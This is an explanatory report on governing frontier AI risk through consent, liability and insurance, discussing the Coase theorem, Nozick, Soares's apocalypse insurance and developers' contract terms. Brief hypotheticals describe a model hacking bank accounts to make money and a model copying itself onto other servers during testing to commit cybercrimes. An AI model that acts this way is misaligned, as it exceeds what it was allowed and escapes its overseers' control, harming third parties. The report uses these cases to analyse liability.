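# Governing risky frontier AI deployment through voluntary exchange and liability

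## What does it mean to govern AI risk by consent, liability and insurance?

Governing AI risk by consent, liability and insurance means letting the company that built a dangerous AI system decide whether to deploy it, without official approval, but making the company pay for the danger it creates. People who face a risk can agree to bear it for a price. People who are harmed without having agreed can sue. Insurers pay when such suits succeed, so they charge the company in advance according to how dangerous they judge the system to be. Economists and lawyers developed these ideas for polluting factories and careless drivers long before anyone used them for AI, and much of the current dispute is about how well they fit AI.

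### Frontier AI and its deployment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems currently available. Each is built on a foundation model, which its developer first trains on enormous amounts of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improves with further training. Earlier AI models were narrow: one might drive a car and another diagnose a disease, but neither could do the other's job. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan stresses how much foundation models differ from these. The same model can write software, assist with research and deal with customers, and increasingly it can form and carry out complex plans. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model more precisely, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later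 rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Deployment means putting a model to use. Most frontier developers let outsiders use a model only through a website or a programming interface, so that the developer can watch for suspicious requests, cut off a user or correct the model. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Ramakrishnan points out that a person with modest technical skill can remove the model's safeguards. Structured access falls between these two approaches. For example, a developer might give trusted researchers the weights and the general public only the interface.

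A developer can also deploy a model without releasing it. A system used only internally can still hurt outsiders if it breaks out of its developer's computers, so in terms of risk, internal use is deployment too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it performs real tasks such as writing the company's code or helping to design its next model. Internal systems often run with fewer safeguards. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a system change experimental code or launch training runs, which no public chatbot can do. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to outsiders, but it regulates internal use separately. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of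 any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### Who bears the risk

Customers who have chosen to deal with the developer may still be harmed, for example by following a chatbot's bad advice or buying a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down their systems. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls these product accidents, and argues that the market already gives developers some incentive to prevent them, because customers pay less for a product they think is unsafe. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, which may bias him towards recommending insurance.) The incentive is weaker when customers cannot tell how safe the product is.

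Other victims have no dealings with the developer but can be identified, at least after the event. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a user who tells a model to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts, although neither the user nor the developer intended this. The account holders are identifiable third parties, as is an author whose copyrighted work a model reproduces. A developer may have no customers when it creates such victims. Trout imagines a model that copies itself onto other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

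Losses can also fall on the public at large, so widely that nobody could list the victims, as with AI-made interference in an election. In late 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, a coalition of nonprofit groups sued five large developers in San Francisco, alleging that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity. The groups want the court to block the development of AI models, whereas an ordinary accident victim wants money for a loss already suffered.

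A single event can affect all of these people. A computer worm that escapes from a developer's test environment and spreads to millions of machines will affect some of the developer's customers, many strangers, and perhaps services that everybody relies on.

### Three ways to make the risk-taker pay

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision or deal that causes it. For example, the owner of a polluting factory counts wages and fuel as costs but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if its owner bore the full cost, as Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) regards externalities as the central problem of frontier AI, because developers create risks, some of them catastrophic, that they do not bear. A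 contract between developer and customer cannot be relied on to solve this problem, since a deal can benefit both of them and still do more harm than good when its effects on other people are included.

The most direct remedy is to let the people at risk refuse, so that the developer has to offer them enough money or safety to win their consent. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such bargaining could deal with externalities if, among other conditions, transaction costs were low. These are the costs of finding the people affected, agreeing terms with them and enforcing the agreement. They are modest when a developer bargains with a corporate customer, but much higher when it has to bargain with everyone who has a bank account.

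When there was no prior agreement, injured people can turn to tort law, which lets them sue in civil court for harm that others have done them. A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers who have no contract with it. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

The strength of that reason depends partly on the liability rule. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Strict liability already covers certain abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger, for which the neighbour must pay even after taking reasonable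 precautions. In the case of the escaped worm, a court applying negligence would have to decide whether the developer's containment measures were good enough. Under strict liability, the court could skip that question but would still have to find that the developer's model caused the damage. On Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

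A company can buy insurance against liability. It pays a premium, and the insurer promises to cover losses of a stated kind up to a stated limit. The traditional purpose is to spread risk so that one bad year does not ruin a company. But because the insurer pays for a client's accidents, it also has a motive to prevent them. It can charge careless clients more, inspect their practices, demand particular safeguards or refuse cover. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims, so the threat of a lawsuit often affects a company through its premium.

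Insurance can also make matters worse by creating moral hazard, where people have less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. A developer with generous cover may worry less about an accident than one with none. Insurance therefore reduces harm on balance only if the insurer's pressure on developers to take care outweighs this effect. Liability insurance also depends on the underlying law, because an insurer has no liability to price if no one can successfully sue.

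### Taxes and rules set in advance

The state plays a larger role in older answers to externalities. In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by an amount equal to the harm they do to others. Polluters would then treat that harm as an expense and cut pollution wherever doing so cost less than paying the tax.

Weil thinks such a tax fits carbon dioxide better than AI. It makes sense to tax each ton of carbon dioxide because its contribution to the risk of climate damage is fairly well understood, while tracing a particular flood to a particular emitter is extremely difficult. With AI, he expects that the risk added by a given laboratory decision will be hard to estimate, but that any resulting harm will more often be traceable to a particular system and its developer. That favours charging for harm after it occurs. The accidents in question have mostly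 not happened yet, so this remains a prediction, and Weil says the tracing will be imperfect.

Rules set in advance are licences, tests, audits and prohibitions that apply before any harm occurs. A regulator might forbid a company to release a model until it passes certain tests, and penalise a company that skips them even if no one is hurt. Under liability, the company chooses its own precautions and is legally responsible for any harm that results.

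The approaches also differ in who has to estimate the risk, and when. A tax authority or regulator must do it beforehand, usually knowing less about the technology than the company does. An insurer must also do it beforehand, but with its own money at stake. A court does it after a specific failure, so it has more evidence, but by then someone has been hurt. Weil concludes that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. Van der Merwe and colleagues give it an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. The two positions overlap somewhat, since Weil would also support compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. He concedes that this is a bit of a hybrid, because a developer that could neither obtain affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy.

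### An invented example

This invented case uses figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer can earn $4bn by deploying a new AI system. Without a safeguard, the deployment has a 1% chance of doing $500bn of harm to third parties, so the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $5bn. A safeguard costing $1bn would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $1bn. The developer has $50bn in assets. For simplicity, suppose that the $4bn is the deployment's entire benefit to anyone.

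| | No deployment | Deployment without safeguard | Deployment with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $4bn | $4bn |
| Cost of safeguard | $0 | $0 | $1bn |
| Expected harm to third parties | $0 | $5bn | $1bn |
| Net result for society | $0 | −$1bn | +$2bn |
| Net result for a developer that pays for no harm | $0 | +$4bn | +$3bn |

On average, society loses $1bn if the developer deploys without the safeguard and gains $2bn if it deploys with it. A developer that doesn't have to pay for harm considers only the bottom row. Because the safeguard would reduce its profit by $1bn, it deploys without it and earns $4bn, while third parties bear an expected loss of $5bn.

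A Pigouvian tax equal to the expected harm would lead the developer to buy the safeguard. The developer would owe $5bn without the safeguard and $1bn with it, so it would lose $1bn without it and make $2bn with it, the same net figures as for society. The certainty of having to compensate every victim in full would have the same effect on average, although the developer would then pay nothing in most cases and an enormous sum in a few.

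The developer decides both whether to install the safeguard and whether to deploy at all. The first decision concerns its care level, or how carefully it does something, and the second concerns its activity level, or how much of it it does. If there had been no safeguard to buy, the right choice would have been not to deploy, and a good system of incentives must be able to produce that result too.

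### When the mechanisms would work

Economists can show that under ideal conditions liability leads companies to take the efficient amount of care, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. According to Trout, these conditions include perfectly rational actors with perfect information, no market failures and courts that work properly. In practice, whether liability has this effect depends on whether the risks are known, causes can be traced, victims can sue and defendants can pay.

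In the invented example, everyone knows that the chance of disaster is 1%, but no one has such a figure for a real frontier system. Neither individuals nor insurers can sensibly price a risk they know nothing about. Internal deployment is especially hard to judge from outside because, as Kwon and Casper observe, it produces no user reports, independent tests or press coverage, and outsiders learn mostly what the company decides to disclose. Liability may even make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the novel dangers of their own models.

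A victim who sues must connect the injury to the developer's conduct. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Other connections are real but too remote for any court to impose liability. LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes a developer that publishes details that help slower rivals catch up, which prompts the leading companies to hurry and take less care. If one of those companies then causes an accident, the developer that published the details has contributed to it, but holding that developer liable would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

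Even a victim who knows who caused the harm needs a legally recognised claim and a loss large enough to justify the expense of suing. Tort law works best for physical injury and property damage, and is hard to apply to a corrupted election or to losses spread across many people or several jurisdictions.

Finally, the defendant must be able to pay the damages. If the developer in the example, which has $50bn in assets, caused $500bn of harm, the victims would bear nine-tenths of the loss even if a court awarded them full damages. The developer's owners would lose the same $50bn whether the harm was $50bn or $500bn. Private insurance may not cover the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market's capacity.

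## Can the people put at risk be asked and paid to accept it?

A developer that had to buy the agreement of everyone it endangered would pay for the danger before deploying anything. Victims would not need to trace the cause of their harm or sue, and a system that did more harm than good could not earn enough to pay for the consent it needed. Economists have worked out when this kind of bargaining succeeds, mostly using examples with two neighbours. Most of the difficulties arise because a frontier AI system may endanger a hundred million people and might kill some of them.

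### The Coase theorem

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that stopping a factory's smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory's owner and customers, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. Economists who followed Pigou had treated the factory as the cause of the harm and asked how to restrain it. Coase went on to ask whether the side the law favours affects whether the more serious harm is avoided.

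His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's field and eat the crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, he must pay the farmer $3, and he keeps the steer only if the extra meat is worth more than the $3 plus his other costs. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give the steer up, so he forgoes $3 if he keeps it. The steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size, and liability affects only who pays whom.

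Coase found the same pattern in real disputes. In 1879 a London doctor won a court order against a confectioner whose machinery shook his consulting room. If the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's, the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with it. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop. Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. When rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the most valuable arrangement, whoever holds the right at the start.

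The theorem needs both conditions. Nobody can sell a right until the law has settled who owns it, and Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that this assumption also requires perfect knowledge and rules out people who benefit from a bargain without paying their share. They add that even when all this holds, the starting rights can affect the outcome, because they make some people richer and others poorer, and what someone will pay for quiet depends on how much money they have.

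The hypothetical developer from the previous section illustrates how the theorem would apply to AI. It can earn $4bn by deploying, and a $1bn safeguard would cut the expected harm from $5bn to $1bn. Suppose the system endangers 100 million people equally and each values the risk at its expected cost.

| Per person at risk | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Most the developer could pay | $40 | $30 |
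| Expected harm | $50 | $10 |
| Surplus to share | −$10 | $20 |

If these people have a right to refuse, the developer cannot buy their consent to the unsafe version, because they want at least $50 each and it can offer at most $40. It can buy their consent to the safer version for between $10 and $30 each. If the developer instead has a right to deploy as it likes, the people at risk can pay it to install the safeguard, which costs $10 a head and saves each of them $40. The developer installs the safeguard in both cases. But each person receives between $10 and $30 in the first case and pays between $10 and $40 for the lower risk in the second, and the theorem does not determine which is fairer.

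Coase did not expect private bargains to solve problems of this size. He thought that when smoke affects many people, dealing with it through the market may be expensive, and government regulation is then particularly likely to do better. He also warned that regulation is itself expensive and fallible, and that doing nothing will often be cheapest.

### Consent or compensation

The usual terms for how the law protects a right come from Calabresi and Melamed. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. A homeowner is protected by a property rule against a private buyer, but by a liability rule against a government that wants the land for a road. A property rule would require an AI developer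 to get consent before putting anyone at risk, while a liability rule would let it deploy without asking and pay for the harm.

The law often settles for compensation, even though consent seems more respectful, because bargaining for consent can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8m in total. A town of 100,000 wants the land for a park, which is worth $100 to each citizen, or $10m in total. A sale at a price between those totals would benefit everyone. But each owner can guess that there is $2m in gains to share, and so has a reason to claim that his parcel is worth far more than $8,000. If enough owners do this, their combined price exceeds $10m and the town gives up. An owner who refuses a worthwhile deal to get a bigger share of the gains is called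 a holdout.

The buyers have a similar problem, because some citizens will say the park is worth nothing to them and hope that others will pay for it. Under a liability rule, the town avoids both problems by valuing the land, paying the owners that amount and taxing the citizens to cover it. But an owner with a sentimental attachment to his parcel may really value it at $12,000 and will receive less.

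The case for a liability rule is even stronger for accidents. A property rule would require drivers to negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit and agree on a price for an arm or a leg. Many worthwhile activities would stop. And after an accident, a victim can always plausibly say he would never have sold his leg at the price offered, so a court has to set its value.

Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the law does not allow people to sell at all. One reason for such a ban is that a sale may hurt so many outsiders that compensating them all would plainly cost more than any buyer would pay. Prohibiting the sale is then cheaper than setting up a system to work out the price. Another reason is that nobody can measure the harm objectively enough.

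### Nozick on imposing risk

These arguments are about efficiency. A person who believes in strong individual rights may reply that nobody may endanger others without their permission, however efficient it would be. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this view in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He also rejected the opposite view, that people may do anything to others so long as they pay.

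He had two main reasons for not letting people harm others as long as they pay for it. The first is that if anyone could break your arm and then compensate you, you would be afraid even if you knew you would be paid in full. So would all the people whose arms were never broken, and they would receive nothing. The second is that compensation that only makes up for a loss gives the victim none of the gains from trade, while a person whose consent was needed could have bargained for part of the profit. In the invented example, a developer that pays $10 a head under a liability rule keeps the whole $20 surplus.

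Nozick thought a ban on imposing any risk without consent would be worse. Almost everything people do carries some small chance of injuring someone, and they often can't tell in advance whom to ask. He saw no principled way to decide, within a theory of natural rights, what probability of violating someone's rights is low enough to accept. He proposed allowing many risky actions if whoever performs them compensates the people they actually injure.

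That leaves those who could not pay and have no insurance. Forbidding them to act restricts people who may never hurt anyone, but letting them act makes others bear the risk. Nozick concluded that a community may forbid an action it finds too risky if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. That person might have driven all his life without an accident, so the people who are safer because he doesn't drive owe him something, such as help with the cost of taxis.

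Nozick thought that people who prohibit a risky activity should compensate those they stop, but he had in mind activities that most people engage in and that matter to their lives. They would owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on an unwilling stranger. Where compensation was due, it had to remove the disadvantage but did not have to replace every lost benefit. Deploying a frontier AI system is hardly an everyday activity, so by Nozick's test, a government that stopped a deployment because the developer could not cover the risk would probably owe it little or nothing, though he did not discuss such a case.

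### Asking 100 million people

In the invented example, the bargain over the safer system creates a surplus of $20 per person. If finding a person, explaining the risk, recording an answer and making the payment costs the developer more than $20, the bargain fails, even though everyone could have gained from it without these costs. If they come to $15, the bargain is still worthwhile, but administration takes three-quarters of the surplus.

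Easy communication would not be enough, because under a property rule everyone has to agree. If each person independently had only a one in ten million chance of refusing, the developer should expect about ten refusals among 100 million people. The probability of no refusals would be (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000,000, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%.

Some of those ten would object sincerely. Others might hold out for more money, and the temptation would be much greater than in the case of the park, because once everybody else has signed, the last person's signature is worth nearly all of the developer's remaining profit. The developer also couldn't leave out the people who refuse, the way a builder can sometimes route a road around a stubborn owner's house, because deploying a system that might break into any bank account puts every account holder at risk.

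### Soares's apocalypse insurance

In 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied the idea of consent to the largest possible harm. He was responding to the charge that people who otherwise favour free markets contradict themselves when they call for a halt to AI development. He argued that a free market depends on people paying for the damage they do. If a neighbour's factory covers your garden in lead dust, billing him for the damage does not violate liberty.

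Soares thinks people who could cause more damage than they could pay for should be insured. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing damage ten times greater than their means, they can pool money in advance to cover the one of them expected to cause it. Someone who takes such a risk without insurance keeps any gains but leaves the losses to others. Soares regards this as a form of theft, and thinks a society should stop people from taking uninsured risks in the same ways it stops thieves.

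Ordinary insurance pays after the event, which is useless if the event kills everyone. An insurer could sell a policy against the end of the world very cheaply because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore proposed that "apocalypse insurance" should pay out first. The developer would immediately pay every person whose life it was risking, as the price of being allowed to risk it. He compares this to aircraft, which might fall on the houses beneath them. One could in principle charge airlines a tiny sum for each person they fly over, which would give them a reason to build safer planes. He thinks the risk from AI is large and the sum would be enormous.

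Requiring people's consent before putting them at risk is, in economic terms, a property rule for human lives. Its moral premise is that imposing an uncovered risk is theft, which Nozick left unsettled. On that premise, someone can be a thief without ever causing a loss, and Nozick worried that a society that prohibited all such risks would not be very free. Other libertarians are stricter about what counts as aggression. Murray Rothbard insisted in *The Ethics of Liberty* that only an immediate and direct threat justifies force, because vague future dangers could excuse any amount of tyranny. One reader raised this view against Soares but saw it as a weakness in Rothbard's theory. A committed libertarian could still use it to reject the comparison with theft.

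One critic who replied to Soares online tried to calculate the bill. He started with a 0.38% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, a figure from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). He valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or roughly $2,000tn, and spread the payment over 77 equal yearly instalments. That came to about $100bn a year. By the same arithmetic, anyone with a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1m a year, which struck him as almost cheating.

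The critic acknowledged that this was a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. $100bn a year shared among eight billion people is about $12 each. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10m when they assess safety rules. At $10m per death, compensation for a 0.38% chance of death would be $38,000 per person, or about $13tn for the population of the United States. The total therefore depends heavily on what the compensation is supposed to cover, and most of the plausible totals are more than any company could pay.

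Soares had suggested that developers might pay partly out of the wealth their technology would create. The same critic thought this could make the plan almost worthless. A company that intends to keep 10% of the universe after building a superintelligence, and give humanity the rest, could offer to keep 9% instead. On paper, that offer is worth far more than any premium, but it changes nothing in the present and leaves the company as dangerous as before. But requiring developers to pay the premium in cash could block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it a paradise.

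Another critic doubted that everyone has a price. He would accept a 16% chance of death for $1m, but if he already had $50m he would not accept it at any price. Since the developer has to satisfy everybody, one rich person could block the project. He also objected that no one could say what probability the payment should be based on. If probabilities are degrees of belief, they differ from person to person, and if they are frequencies, there is no record of past apocalypses to calculate them from.

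Soares agreed that the plan was underspecified and said he had not meant to propose a workable policy. He was defending the claims that risking other people's property or lives without being able to pay is an indirect, probabilistic kind of theft, and that when the danger is to everyone's life, the payment has to reach individuals beforehand. If those claims are right, he argued, a society that lets AI companies proceed at the current level of understanding is making a serious mistake, even by the standards of someone who wants very little government. The objections about price and payment do not weaken this conclusion. They may even support it, since a property rule forbids anyone from imposing a risk if they cannot afford to buy the consent of the people exposed to it.

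He nevertheless wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development until people know how to do it safely. Ideally, he thinks, people would refuse to trade with companies that do not cover their risks, but he doesn't believe the actual world could organise this. Governments have at least managed some cooperation over nuclear weapons. He calls them a last resort and is not confident that they will succeed.

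### Bargaining through AI agents

The cost of mass bargaining may fall. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes that everyone could have a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. In one of his examples, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay it or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for letting a factory increase its emissions. Krier expects a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. If he is right, reaching each of the 100 million people in the invented example would use up hardly any of the $20 surplus.

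Economists have taken up the general idea. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that agents could learn prices, negotiate, draft contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. This could make some markets practical that were too demanding for people because everyone had to rank thousands of options.

Shahidi and colleagues also describe problems that arise when AI makes bargaining easier. When anyone can easily write a tailored job application, employers receive too many to read. An agent may get its owner's preferences wrong, or the owner may be unable to state them, and both problems get worse as the choice becomes more complicated. One person can also use agents to create many false identities. If a developer offered up to $30 to everyone at risk, it would attract many false claims, so the scheme would need a reliable way to prove that each claimant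 was a real and distinct person. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will make people better off overall, and they exclude superintelligent AI from their analysis.

Easier communication does not by itself solve the problem of holdouts, for which Krier proposes separate remedies. In his main example, a builder wants to put up an ugly building and needs the neighbours' agreement. The neighbours form a club, and each member privately enters the lowest sum they would accept. Software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every member receives the same price if the deal goes through, so exaggerating mainly risks losing the deal.

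How well this works depends on how the software treats the most demanding member. If the common price has to satisfy everybody, that member sets it, and in the invented example a single entry above $30 among 100 million would block the deal. If the price has to satisfy only most members, the deal can still go ahead, but the others are paid a sum they did not accept, as under a liability rule, with the club setting the sum instead of a court. Krier says that joining would be voluntary, so the people most opposed to a risk could stay outside and keep their veto.

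He would therefore also tax stated prices, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. People would regularly pay a percentage of the value they claim for a right, so exaggerating it would cost them money. A group that blocks a project would also have to reimburse everyone else for the benefits they lost.

This has an odd result when the danger is to life, though it may be reasonable for a view or a quiet street. Suppose the tax is 1% a year and a woman would honestly want $1m to let a developer endanger her. She would owe $10,000 a year for refusing. If her refusal stopped the deployment, she could also owe the $2bn surplus that the others had hoped to share. Only the very rich could afford to use their original right to refuse, and everyone else would be nearly obliged to accept the danger.

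Krier concedes that agents cannot decide who should hold a right in the first place, which he calls a constitutional choice. He also concedes that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash, and that most people demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He wants some questions settled by equal votes instead of money. He accepts that courts must still enforce the agreements, and that no one can reliably enforce an agreement against the government.

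His largest concession concerns catastrophes. A terrorist with a pathogen would not negotiate, and he thinks a discovery that let one person threaten civilisation would be impossible to price. He thinks the state should simply prohibit such dangers. Soares reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He believes that a price exists in principle but that the world has no means of collecting it.

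### Death, future people and disagreement about the odds

A risk of death does not by itself rule out consent. People accept small risks of death for money when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay. If a life is valued at $10m, a one in a million chance of death is valued at $10, the same as the expected harm per person from the safer system in the invented example. If the risk is small enough, then, a developer might be able to pay people enough to accept it.

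The price of accepting a risk of death rises faster than its probability, because money is of little use to someone who is unlikely to live to spend it. A person who faces an ordinary fatal risk can leave the payment to his children, but if the danger is to everyone, the children would die too. Many people would refuse a substantial chance of that at any price, and a single refusal is enough to stop the deal. A liability rule cannot get around the refusal, because after an extinction there would be no court to award damages and no one to receive them. Calabresi and Melamed's scheme then leaves only prohibition, for cases in which the total price would clearly exceed anything a buyer could pay. Someone still has to judge which cases those are, and a developer who thinks the risk is one in a billion will disagree with a critic who thinks it is one in ten.

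People not yet born cannot agree to a risk or spend a payment for accepting it. A disaster that wiped out humanity would prevent them from ever existing, and Soares lists as unsolved whether they count as parties to the bargain and how anyone would bill a company on their behalf. A public trustee could negotiate for them, but an official would then be setting the value of their interests, as happens under a liability rule, and this would no longer be consent. Krier's agents do not help, because each one learns its owner's wishes from the owner. Young children present a milder version of the same problem, since their parents would have to accept the risk for them.

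The two sides of a voluntary sale don't have to agree on the odds, so in this respect disagreement is less of an obstacle than Soares's critic supposed. Each person at risk can set a price based on their own beliefs. A common estimate is needed only when a public body has to set the payment for everyone.

Requiring unanimity lets the most pessimistic person decide. In the invented example, a disaster would cost each person $5,000, and the developer can pay each at most $30. Anyone who believes that the chance of disaster with the safeguard is above 0.6% will refuse that payment, even if the true chance is 0.2% and everybody else knows it. People who wrongly believe that the system is harmless will sell their consent for almost nothing, so a developer would have an incentive to encourage that belief.

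Some economists want to avoid estimates by making payments depend on what happens. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, argue that both Pigouvian taxes and Coasean bargaining falter when people are uncertain and disagree. In their scheme, each firm's payment equals the gap between its own activity and the average, multiplied by a price that depends on an outcome everyone can observe. They apply it to an AI race in which firms spend too much to take customers from one another. The price is then negative, so firms that invest more than the average pay those that invest less, and the payments add up to zero. No firm has to reveal what it knows, because each acts on its own forecast of the outcome and therefore of the price.

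This could suit a gradual, measurable harm, such as a rise in AI-assisted fraud. The regulator would still need to decide how much each possible outcome matters to society. But the firms pay one another, so third parties would benefit from the restraint without being compensated. Nobody could settle the payments after an extinction. Andrei and Garlappi also assume a very large number of firms, each too small to affect the average, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier AI systems.

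## How much safety do contracts between developers and customers secure?

A developer can bargain much more easily with one business customer than with 100 million strangers. A customer that would lose money when the model fails will pay more for a model that fails less often, so the developer can profit by making the model safer. These contracts work well for losses that the developer or the customer would bear, but badly for losses that would fall on anyone else.

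### What a customer will pay for safety

Suppose an airline uses an AI model to answer a million enquiries a year, and each bad answer costs it $50 in refunds. A model that gives one bad answer per 1,000 enquiries costs the airline $50,000 a year, while a model that gives one per 5,000 costs it $10,000. The airline should be willing to pay up to $40,000 a year more for the better model. If the developer has 100 such customers, the improvement is worth $4m a year to them, so any way of achieving it for less can be profitable.

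A customer will pay extra for a safer model only if it can tell which model is safer. A trial will reveal frequent errors but usually misses rare ones. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a customer that tries it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. A model ten times safer would usually look the same in the trial, so the trial would give the customer no reason to pay extra for it.

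The airline also needs another supplier it can switch to, which is difficult if it has built its software around one model. And it must bear the loss from its chatbot's mistakes. If it could refuse to honour them, its passengers would bear the loss and the airline would care less about accuracy.

### What the contracts contain

Developers' standard terms leave most of the loss with the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its Claude models, neither side generally owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This cap applies to negligence and strict product liability, even if the damage was foreseeable. The terms also rule out claims for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. An airline that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5m when a coding agent disables its booking system could therefore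 recover at most $200,000, and perhaps nothing if its whole loss is missed sales.

Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate. The customer has to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before use. Disputes go to a single arbitrator, and both sides give up jury trials and class actions.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 also capped liability at 12 months' payments and required arbitration. It was a little more generous because OpenAI promised that the service would broadly match its documentation and lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's later terms keep the 12-month cap, the exclusion of indirect damages and compulsory arbitration, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

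Both developers indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, which means they promise to defend the customer and pay the damages if a third party sues. Their standard terms contain no similar promise for claims by people whom the model injures or whose bank accounts it empties. Anthropic's customers must in turn indemnify it against claims that arise from the data they supply or from uses that break its rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also required customers to cover claims related to any application they built with the model, even if they had broken no rule.

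Large customers may negotiate better terms in private. Still, a low cap on liability weakens a developer's incentive to prevent rare failures that no customer can test for, which is where liability is needed most. Frequent errors can lose a developer business whatever the contract says, because customers notice them. A developer with an unusually safe model could advertise its safety by accepting a higher cap, which a rival with a dangerous model could not afford to match. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers such a cap in its standard terms.

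### A model of the market for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety such a market produces when one developer supplies several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the same AI model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a fine, while the developer, which Tsoy calls the provider, suffers no direct loss.

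The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee, decides how much safety training of its own to add, and chooses how much to sell. Leaving aside the fee, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* determines how much extra cost poor training adds. The agency collects *k* training examples and the provider collects *n*. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to an agency than examples from the agency's own business. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's. A larger β means accidents fall faster as training increases.

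Tsoy finds that each agency aims for a certain total amount of safety training and does whatever the provider has not done. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls. Competition pushes the agencies' target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profits, because each agency can lower its costs and take sales from its rivals by having fewer accidents. But fiercer competition can reduce safety spending, because it shrinks the profits that make safety worth paying for.

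The provider may spend too little on training because training benefits every agency, but the provider receives only the part of that benefit it can win in bargaining. In the airline example, a provider that could win half of the customers' $4m gain, or $2m, would not spend $3m on the improvement. The customers would be better off if they jointly paid for it, but separate negotiations do not produce a joint payment.

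Tsoy also considers customers who can switch to a rival provider. In this version, the threat to leave lowers the fee but does not change how much anyone spends on safety, because it affects how the two sides divide the gains from their deal without changing what an additional safety measure is worth to them.

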